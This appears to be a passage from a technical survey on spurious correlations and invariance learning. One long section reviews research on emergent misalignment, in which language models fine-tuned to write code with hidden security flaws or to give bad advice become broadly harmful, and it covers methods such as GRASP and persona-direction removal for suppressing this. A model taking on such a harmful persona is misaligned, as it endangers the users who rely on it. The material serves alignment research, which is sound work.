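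Alavi added the shortcuts artificially, so the experiments don't show how many a natural dataset contains. It is also unclear how real shortcuts interact. *MiMu* (2025), a study of methods for suppressing several shortcuts in transformers, leaves this question open and suggests that one word or image patch may carry information about more than one shortcut.

### Emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation

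Some of the most direct evidence for low rank in language models comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow harmful task causes broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for teaching.

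*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a spurious correlation between a task and a *trait*. The task is writing insecure code, and the trait is the malicious character the examples imply. The two always occur together in training, so the model learns both, then shows the trait even when it isn't doing the task.

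The fine-tuning used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and learns an update $\Delta W$ to add to it. The update is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank can't exceed a limit set in advance. That limit was 32 for the code model and 16 for a model trained on medical advice.

Their theory starts by splitting the gradient of example $i$, for one weight matrix, into a trait part and a task part:

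$$g_i = \underbrace{\alpha_i\, u_S v_S^\top}_{\text{trait}} + \underbrace{\mu_T + \xi_i}_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $v_S$ is the direction in the matrix's input that signals the trait, and $u_S$ is the direction in its output that expresses it. $\mu_T$ is the average task gradient, and $\xi_i$ is what is particular to the example. They make three assumptions:

1. **The trait is coherent.** Every example pushes along the same $u_S v_S^\top$, and only the strength $\alpha_i > 0$ varies.
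2. **The task is complex.** $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, since insecure code, for example, includes many kinds of flaw. The $\xi_i$ are independent and average to zero.
3. **The trait is surprising.** Its average strength $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than the size of $\mu_T$, because the original model didn't expect the trait to accompany the task.

Now treat the update as the sum of $N$ such gradients. The trait contributes $N\bar\alpha$ along a single direction. The average task gradient contributes at most $N\|\mu_T\|/\sqrt{r_T}$ along any one direction, and the $\xi_i$ partly cancel, leaving something that grows only as $\sqrt N$. If the trait is the largest of these, it dominates the top singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ of $\Delta W$, which are the output and input directions of the largest rank-1 part of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved that

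$$|u_1 \cdot u_S|\,|v_1 \cdot v_S| \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right),$$

where $\tau$ bounds the typical size of $\xi_i$. A value of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

If the trait is twice as strong as the average task gradient and the task has 25 directions, the bound with plenty of data is $1 - 2 \times 0.5/5 = 0.8$. With only one task direction, the bound would be 0 and would guarantee nothing. More data removes only the last term, because the trait and the average task gradient grow at the same rate.

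### Why a shared trait is a favourable case

The result depends mostly on the first assumption, that every example contains the same trait. All $N$ contributions from the trait then add up along one direction, while the varied task contributions are spread over many. The insecure-code data come close to meeting this assumption, because the examples were all generated from the same instructions to include subtle, hidden flaws.

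If the trait instead takes ten unrelated forms, each with its own direction and each present in a tenth of the examples, it has rank 10. In the numerical example, each form then has an average strength of $0.2\,\|\mu_T\|$, the same as each of the 25 task directions, so strength no longer distinguishes the trait from the task. ImageNet, with feeders in some pictures and graffiti in others, seems closer to this case.

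Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also extended the theorem to traits with $k$ directions. Recovery then requires even the weakest of these directions to be stronger than the task directions and the noise.

### Blocking one direction in each matrix

Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model twice. The first run is ordinary LoRA, and its only purpose is to provide $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each weight matrix. The second starts again from the original model and removes one component from every gradient:

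$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^\top.$$

Unlike concept erasure, GRASP keeps whatever the original model had along that direction and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. The method needs no labels for the trait.

| Training data and model size | Measure of the trait | Ordinary LoRA | GRASP | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion parameters | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
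| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning posts on personal finance, 1.5 billion | Increase in right-leaning answers | 13.7 points | 6.1 points | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. In the first two experiments, the task itself is harmful. The task scores measure how often the model writes insecure code and how closely its medical answers follow the instructions to give subtly bad advice. GRASP kept 98% of the code score while removing all the measured misalignment. The evaluation used 800 answers, so the true misalignment rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

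The political experiment is the most natural of the three, because people wrote the posts for their own reasons, but it is also the furthest from the theory. Only 2,385 of the 3,407 posts leaned right and the rest were neutral, so the trait wasn't in every example. Almost half of the political drift remained. The better task score is also less impressive given that the model scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA made its financial advice worse. GRASP may have helped by blocking part of that harmful update.

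### What was assumed and what was measured

The split of the gradient, the single shared direction and the greater strength of the trait are all assumptions. Treating $\Delta W$ as a sum of gradients is another, since in real training the gradients change as the weights do. Training for an educational purpose produces little misalignment, which gives some indirect support to the assumption that the trait is stronger.

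Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the singular values and the effect of blocking the first direction. They report a gap after the first singular value in all three experiments. In the medical model, the first value was 2.3 times the second on average over 196 weight matrices and accounted for 60.2% of the update's variance. In the political model, the ratio was 2.8 and the share was 63.4%. The later values decreased gradually.

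A gap shows that one direction dominates the update, but not that this direction represents the trait. It could equally represent something else that all the examples share, such as their format or tone. The gap would be evidence for a low-rank trait only if it were missing, or much smaller, after fine-tuning on similar data without the trait. The interventions are stronger evidence, because blocking the direction in the code and medical models reduced the trait far more than it reduced task performance.

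"Rank 1" here also means one direction per weight matrix, so GRASP blocked 196 directions in the medical model and 448 in the code model. These directions may all be parts of one mechanism, but the theory treats each matrix separately and doesn't show that they are.

Other results suggest a trait can involve more than the first direction. In the medical model, GRASP reduced the share of the update along the blocked direction from an average of 0.72 to 0.015. If the remaining misalignment exceeds what the original model would have shown, it must have come mostly through other directions.

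Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried a direction obtained by comparing labelled misaligned and aligned answers. Blocking it lowered misalignment in the code model to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but misalignment rose to 3.3% after two. They conclude that the model had learned new directions for the trait. Blocking GRASP's own direction kept misalignment at zero through three passes.

### One misalignment direction or several?

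For the first assumption, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues rely on two 2025 papers, by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) summarise both in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Turner and colleagues simplified the fine-tuning as far as they could, to a rank-1 update of a single weight matrix. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports that misalignment can appear with single rank-1 updates.

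Soligo and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector to a normal model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also cites evidence of similar directions in independently fine-tuned models.

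These experiments show that one direction can be enough to cause or reduce broad misalignment. They don't measure how many directions are involved, because the method fixed the number at one in both cases. The experimenters limited the update to rank 1, and the difference between two averages is always a single vector, as it was for the land and water backgrounds. The results don't rule out other directions, and Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

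Wang and colleagues found several directions in GPT-4o that control misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Of 2.1 million features, they examined the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after harmful fine-tuning, then kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", alone separated all the misaligned models they tested from the aligned ones.

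The ten features had different effects. Steering the model with the toxic persona feature made it recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Different training sets also activated different combinations of features. Ten isn't a rank, because the number depends on where the researchers stopped and the directions are correlated. But a single measure of misalignment can combine several kinds of behaviour that have different directions.

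In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared directions from four kinds of harmful data in Qwen2.5 models: insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. They whitened the activations first because a few high-variance directions can otherwise make unrelated vectors look similar. Whitening reduced the cosine similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

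After whitening, the code and medical directions had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. When the researchers repeated the code fine-tuning with different random seeds, the directions had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise doesn't explain the low values. Removing a medical model's own direction from its activations lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the code model's direction didn't help. If each new kind of harmful data adds a mostly new direction, the number of directions will grow with the variety of the data.

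*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found much more sharing in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and took the four main directions of difference in each of four subject areas. These subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with 0.08% for random ones. Part of the disagreement may arise because the two studies extract their directions differently and Nadaf didn't whiten the activations for this comparison. Nadaf also fixed the number of directions at four in advance.

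Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect. This is strong evidence that a few directions can be necessary for misalignment to develop. But the model also no longer learned the bad advice it was trained to give, so removing the subspace may have removed its ability to play any reckless character.

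When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight gradients instead, misalignment hardly changed (26.6%, compared with 26.7%). GRASP also edits gradients, and it works, but it blocks the largest direction of the update itself. In Nadaf's model, only 0.3% of the finished update lay in the activation subspace. A low count in a model's activations therefore can't be assumed to hold for its weights.

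### When the fine-tuning method limits the rank

Most of this evidence comes from LoRA, which limits the rank of the update, and that limit can affect whether the model learns the trait at all. When Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers was 10.4% with a rank-1 update, 1.3% with rank 64, and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit.

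Their explanation is that a rank-1 update has too little capacity to learn the many details of insecure code, so training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contains. With more capacity, the model can learn the task without strengthening the persona. If this is right, the low-rank method partly creates the low-rank trait that researchers measure. The pattern didn't appear in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, so it may not be general.

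The result was different for bad medical advice. Full fine-tuning on it produced about 22% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt then rebuilt the model using only the largest singular directions of the update, and misalignment rose steadily as they kept more directions, up to the maximum tested, 256 per matrix. This high count comes from a single trained model, but it is the closest thing to a direct count without a LoRA limit.

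## If spurious features span few directions, do few environments suffice?

Few environments suffice if the link between spurious features and label can change in only a few directions and the training environments vary it in all of them. If the number of these directions, the shift rank, is $r$, then $r + 1$ environments are needed, however many spurious variables there are. A low attribute rank in a network's representation is weaker evidence that few environments suffice, because it limits $r$ only if the attribute affects the features in the same way everywhere.

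### Replacing $d_e$ with $r$

The following derivation is original, although it starts from the data model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Suppose the spurious variables have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every environment. A direction $p$ then passes as invariant if some constant $c$ satisfies

$$p \cdot \mu_e = c\,\sigma^2 \qquad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from another's leaves $p \cdot (\mu_e - \mu_{e'}) = 0$, so a passing direction is perpendicular to every difference between training means.

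Now suppose that all the spurious means that can occur, in training or in use, lie in an $r$-dimensional space through the origin. If the differences between training means span this space, $p$ is perpendicular to all of it, so $p \cdot \mu = 0$ for every possible mean $\mu$ and the feature $p \cdot z_e$ is pure noise. $E$ environments have at most $E - 1$ independent differences, so $r + 1$ environments can be enough, whatever the value of $d_e$.

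Mixing in core variables doesn't change the number of environments IRM needs when the variances are equal. If the variances differ, IRM generally needs one more, for a total of $r + 2$, just as it needs one more when counting by $d_e$.

The 100 pixels that all respond to the background can each be treated as normally distributed around a class mean. If the background matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, the means are $0.8y$ and $0.6y$ in every pixel. A weighted sum of these pixels is invariant across the two environments only if its weights add up to zero, in which case the background cancels. Two environments are therefore enough, whereas a count based on $d_e$ gives 101.

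This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose failure result requires linearly independent training means. An $r$-dimensional space contains at most $r$ linearly independent vectors, so if $E$ is larger than $r$ but no larger than $d_e$, the theorem guarantees neither success nor failure.

Wang and colleagues' class-average method gives the same count without any condition on the variances, because the averages differ only within the $r$-dimensional space.

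For IRM, the assumption of normal distributions matters too. The false solution that Kamath and colleagues found can be written as $0.625X_1 + 0.331X_2$, where $X_2$ is a single binary spurious input. This solution passes the linear constraint in every environment, so adding environments never removes it. Subtracting class averages would remove $X_2$ with two environments.

### Counting environments for several attributes

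The next step connects $r$ to attributes, and it is also an original derivation. Suppose an attribute has $K$ values, and value $a$ gives the spurious features the average $m_a$ in every environment, whatever the label. Environments then differ only in how often each value occurs with each label. For a given label, the averages in two environments differ by

$$\sum_a \big[P_e(a \mid y) - P_{e'}(a \mid y)\big]\, m_a.$$

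The coefficients add up to zero, so this difference is a combination of the $K - 1$ vectors $m_a - m_1$, and $r$ is at most $K - 1$. This is the strongest case for the low-dimensional view, because the spurious link can change only along the directions that within-label erasure removes.

Eight binary attributes have $2^8 = 256$ combinations, but the count depends on how their effects combine:

| Spurious attributes | Largest possible $r$ | Environments |
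|---|---|---|
| One binary background | 1 | 2 |
| One background with four kinds of scene | 3 | 4 |
| Eight binary attributes, each adding its own fixed vector | 8 | 9 |
| Eight binary attributes whose effects also depend on pairs | 36 | 37 |
| Eight binary attributes, with a separate effect for every combination | 255 | 256 |

The fourth row adds one direction for each of the 28 pairs. All the numbers depend on the environments varying the attributes separately. Suppose that in one environment the background matches the label 90% of the time and a watermark matches it 80% of the time, and that these rates are swapped in a second environment. If the two features have the same size and the same independent noise, their sum has exactly the same relation to the label in both environments. A classifier could rely on the sum and fail wherever both attributes mislead, so this case needs a third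 environment.

More classes can reduce the number of environments needed, since each class supplies its own differences. For example, a search of ImageNet found 322 harmful features but allowed at most ten per class. If each feature varies mainly within its own class, 11 environments could expose all 322, but they would have to vary each class's features separately.

### Why attribute rank can understate shift rank

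A probe measures only labelled attributes. In the watermark example, a probe for the background would find one direction, which suggests two environments, but $r$ is 2. This problem is probably common, because invariance learning is most useful when nobody has a complete list of the spurious attributes.

A proxy can also follow the label equally closely in every training environment. If 90% of cows stand on grass in each country, the countries' averages don't differ along the grass direction, so grass passes the test just as the animal's shape does. Adding a hundred more such countries would not help, and the link between cows and grass could still change where the classifier is later used.

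The limit of $K - 1$ also fails if a value looks different at a new site, as in the earlier pixel example. A lake might be frozen, and ice might change the representation in a direction that open water never did. Researchers measure attribute rank on images like those the network was trained on, so they can't tell from it how the network will respond to ice.

A result from Wang and colleagues suggests that having the required number of environments isn't enough in practice, even when the test backgrounds also appear in training. They used two Waterbirds environments, water and land, which is the right number for one binary attribute. But the worst-group accuracy of their class-average method was more than 11 points below the 87.7% reached by networks trained with reweighted groups. They estimated the directions from training images, including only 56 waterbirds on land, so the estimates may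 not have fit the test images well. Their covariance method did better, which suggests that the background also affected the variances.

The limit of $K - 1$ applies to the averages of any fixed set of features, even non-linear ones. But non-linear encoding causes a different problem for the $r + 1$ argument, which assumes that the learner only chooses a direction in a fixed space. A network that also trains its representation has many more ways to satisfy the constraint, and it can turn background information that linear erasure left behind into a new linear feature.

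Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that it is "simply wrong" to think each environment removes one degree of freedom in the non-linear case. Their counterexample requires test inputs unlike those in training. If attributes have fixed effects and every group appears in training, a new environment changes only the proportions of familiar kinds of input, so this particular failure can't occur. It can occur if the effects change, as in the frozen lake example.

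### How different the environments are

The number of environments limits how many directions they can expose, but says nothing about how clearly they expose them. Zhou and colleagues, in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed both. In their model, the label is a linear function of $k$ core features plus noise. Each of the other $d - k$ features equals the label times a strength that depends on the environment, plus noise. If $\mu_e$ is the vector of strengths in environment $e$, the *environment-difference matrix* is

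$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e < e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top.$$

Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the training environments differ, which is at most $|\mathcal{E}| - 1$ for $|\mathcal{E}|$ environments. Apart from exceptional coincidences, a rank of $d - k$ is enough to identify the core features. This takes at least $d - k + 1$ environments, the same as the count based on $d_e$. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough when the spurious variation has fewer dimensions, so their result doesn't rule out the $r + 1$ argument.

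At the other extreme, if $\mu_e$ is the same in every environment, all the environments have identical distributions. They proved that even unlimited data can't identify the core features in that case.

Between these extremes, the eigenvalues of $\mathcal{F}$ measure how strongly the environments differ in each direction. In the earlier example with two spurious dimensions, where the first two environments have means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the result depends heavily on the third:

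| Mean of the third environment | Eigenvalues of $\mathcal{F}$ | Directions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 3 and 0 | One |
| $(0.6, 0.6)$ | 3 and 0.04 | Two, but one only faintly |
| $(-1, -1)$ | 9 and 3 | Two |

In their analysis, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue. The second row therefore needs about 75 times as much data as the third, other things being equal, even though both have three environments and full rank.

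Zhou and colleagues also define a separation $\gamma$. In the simplest case, it is the largest difference between any two environments in the mean of any one spurious feature. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least a fixed multiple of $\gamma^2$, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}.$$

In the worst case, no method can recover the core features accurately with fewer than half this number of environments. Some method can when there are more than twice this number, and its squared error falls in proportion to $1/(n|\mathcal{E}|\gamma^2)$, where $n$ is the number of examples per environment.

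Halving the separation $\gamma$ quadruples the number of examples needed, because the denominator is proportional to $\gamma^2$. Suppose a binary feature matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Its averages are $0.4y$ and $0.8y$, a gap of 0.4. If the rates are 80% and 90% instead, the gap falls to 0.2, and the same accuracy requires about four times as much data.

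The total sample size across environments, $n^*|\mathcal{E}|$, doesn't depend on $|\mathcal{E}|$. Once the environments expose every spurious direction, dividing the same data among more environments doesn't help further unless they also differ more.

This formula can't show how much data a problem with low shift rank needs. With $d - k$ or fewer environments, the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is zero and the theorem's assumption fails. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the paper's simulations, which use four core features, 16 spurious features and four environments.

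They still show how much diversity can matter. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the algorithm correctly identified 20% of the core features, which is what choosing four of the 20 features at random would average. At $\gamma = 0.6$, it identified 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share from 70% to 100%.

### Diversity on the standard benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues also compared low and high diversity on image datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

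| Dataset | ERM, low | ERM, high | IRM, low | IRM, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 76% | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 84% | 74% | 86% |

These gains are weaker evidence for diversity than they seem. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" meant removing a spurious correlation that the environments had shared. ERM, which ignores environment labels, gained more from this than IRM did, so IRM's lead fell from 6 points to 1 on CelebA and from 6 to 2 on Waterbirds. Most of the improvement probably came from the weaker correlation.

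The coloured digits are a better test because the experiment varied how much the environments differed in how often colour and label disagreed. IRM's lead over ERM was 7 points with no difference between environments, and it grew only to 8 points with greater diversity. IRM can't identify spurious features from identical environments, so the 7-point lead must have another cause, such as the penalty acting as ordinary regularization.

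Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity before collecting more data. For each feature of an ERM network, they compute how much its correlation with the label varies between environments, then take the median over features. This estimate rose with worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. But the median can miss the case that matters most for the low-dimensional view, where a few units carry the shifting information and the rest are stable. The median is then close to zero even when the environments expose the spurious direction perfectly.

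Zhou and colleagues contrast the low-dimensional shifts in these three datasets with the subtler ones in DomainBed, a collection of domain-generalization tasks, but this is an interpretation because they didn't measure the rank of the shifts. Measuring it would be hard with few environments. Four domains can show at most three directions of change per class, so the measured rank would be low because there are few domains, just as an attribute's rank is 1 because it has two labels.

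### When two environments contain enough information but the search is hard

Even if a few environments determine the answer, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues built a problem with two environments and a single spurious feature whose link to the label shifts between them. The remaining inputs form a long vector $Z$, and the label depends on $Z$ only through one hidden combination of a few entries. Trying every candidate direction would find this combination with a moderate amount of data, but the running time grows exponentially.

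They proved that any fast algorithm for this problem would also solve a sparse-recovery problem. The hardness result depends on their assumption that this second problem is hard, which they don't derive from a standard assumption. The shifting feature is easy to detect, because its covariance with the label differs between the two environments. The hard part is finding the core feature within $Z$, so the result is less worrying for a pretrained network whose representation already makes the core features easy to read.

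Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved a firmer result in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They studied linear regression in two environments with exactly known covariances, so there is no sampling error. Deciding whether any set of variables has the same non-zero least-squares coefficients in both environments is NP-hard. No algorithm can do this in polynomial time for all inputs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even when the environments are diverse enough to identify the correct set.

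With 20 variables, there are about a million sets to check, and each further variable doubles the number. Gu and colleagues also propose a method that penalizes each variable based on how much predictions using it vary between environments. It can find the invariant solution quickly if checking small sets of variables is enough to identify the unstable ones.

Both results describe worst cases. The class-average method avoids the search and needs only standard matrix calculations because it assumes that core features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. Gu and colleagues study a problem in which those distributions can change.

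### IRM with two environments of text

The text-classification study by Grunenwald and colleagues is a direct test of invariance learning with few environments. It used three tasks: deciding whether a book review is helpful, assigning news articles to one of four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each task had a shortcut from one of three sources:

- **The label.** A neutral word such as "moon" or "sun", planted throughout the text, matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
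- **A hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the planted word. The word failed to follow that variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection.** Nothing was planted. The researchers chose texts so that the star rating or the length went with the label in 70% or 90% of cases.

The test data reversed the shortcut. Each entry gives accuracy with ERM, then with IRM.

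| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM had a cost. On new data in which the shortcut still worked, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

In most of these set-ups the shortcut has two values, so the count gives two environments. The news task used four planted words, one per topic, so $r$ could be 3. Two environments can still be enough for that task because each topic supplies its own difference, as in the multiclass argument.

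Grunenwald and colleagues then kept two environments and varied the gap in shortcut strength between them. For planted words that followed the label, the match rates averaged 85%, so a gap of 20 points meant 75% and 95%. With no gap, IRM did no better than ERM. Even small gaps helped, and accuracy on the reversed data tended to rise as the gap widened. This is cleaner evidence that diversity between environments helps than the CelebA and Waterbirds comparisons, because the average strength of the shortcut stayed the same.

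A more realistic experiment used short biographies, with profession as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Names, pronouns and other words all reveal gender, so there are many spurious features but only one binary attribute. The researchers chose ten pairs of professions, each with one mostly male and one mostly female. A person's gender matched the majority for their profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data.

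With two environments, IRM made a *linear* classifier much less dependent on gender and raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. Yet Saillenfest and Lemberger had to remove more than 600 of the 768 directions in BERT's representations of similar biographies to hide gender from a neural network.

The size of the gain varied. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly below guessing. For DJs and paralegals, the average gain of 6.6 points was smaller than its standard deviation across runs. The researchers also flipped 25% of the training labels to make models more likely to use gender as a shortcut. Because they made all the environments by resampling one collection, the words that reveal gender were the same in training and testing. The limit of $K - 1$ relies on this fixed-effects assumption, so the experiment tests the low-dimensional view under favourable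 conditions.

### A direction that two environments may have missed

In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues used actors' names as the shortcut. They replaced an actor's name in 5% of film reviews, mostly putting Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The names matched the sentiment in all of the altered reviews in one environment and in 85% of them in the other. At test time, the researchers compared original reviews with versions containing the misleading name.

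With ERM, the misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points on average. A strong IRM penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points but also lowered accuracy on the original reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 4.9-point figure averages a 14.8-point drop on negative reviews with Freeman's name and a 5.1-point gain on positive reviews with Sandler's. Both names therefore made the classifier more likely to predict "positive".

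Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the pretrained encoder associates the two names with sentiment to different degrees. The shift-rank argument offers another possible explanation. The attribute has three values (Freeman, Sandler and neither), so it can have two directions. The environments differed in which name went with which sentiment, but not in how often either name appeared. They exposed the difference between the two names but not the effect the names share, which is what remained. Testing this would take a third environment in which the names also appeared at different rates in positive and negative reviews.

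### Several spurious dimensions and natural environments

Grunenwald and colleagues tested each shortcut separately, so their results don't show how many environments a classifier needs when several shortcuts shift at once. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by running the linear unit tests with five spurious dimensions.

Example 2 can show whether the shift rank $r$ or $d_e$ sets the number of environments, because mainly the frequencies of its grass and sand patterns change, which keeps $r$ low. The class-average method solved it with only a few environments, which supports using $r$ in place of $d_e$. IRM did much worse on the same data, so it doesn't necessarily benefit from a low shift rank. Example 3 can't separate the effects of $r$ and $d_e$, because the whole vector of spurious means varies and both are 5.

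In all these experiments, the researchers designed the environments so that the shortcut would vary, but it may not vary across natural environments. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker and colleagues (2021) tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM gave little benefit when the environments were text genres, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. On WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, IRM also had no consistent advantage over ordinary training.

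Collecting more sources without knowing what varies between them may therefore add environments without adding useful differences. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped introduce IRM, calls the lack of a recipe for choosing environments a central obstacle to generalizing to new ones. The paper also describes this kind of generalization as "doubly underspecified", because training data cover only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. A low shift rank would reduce the number of environments needed, but someone would still have to find environments that differ in the right directions.
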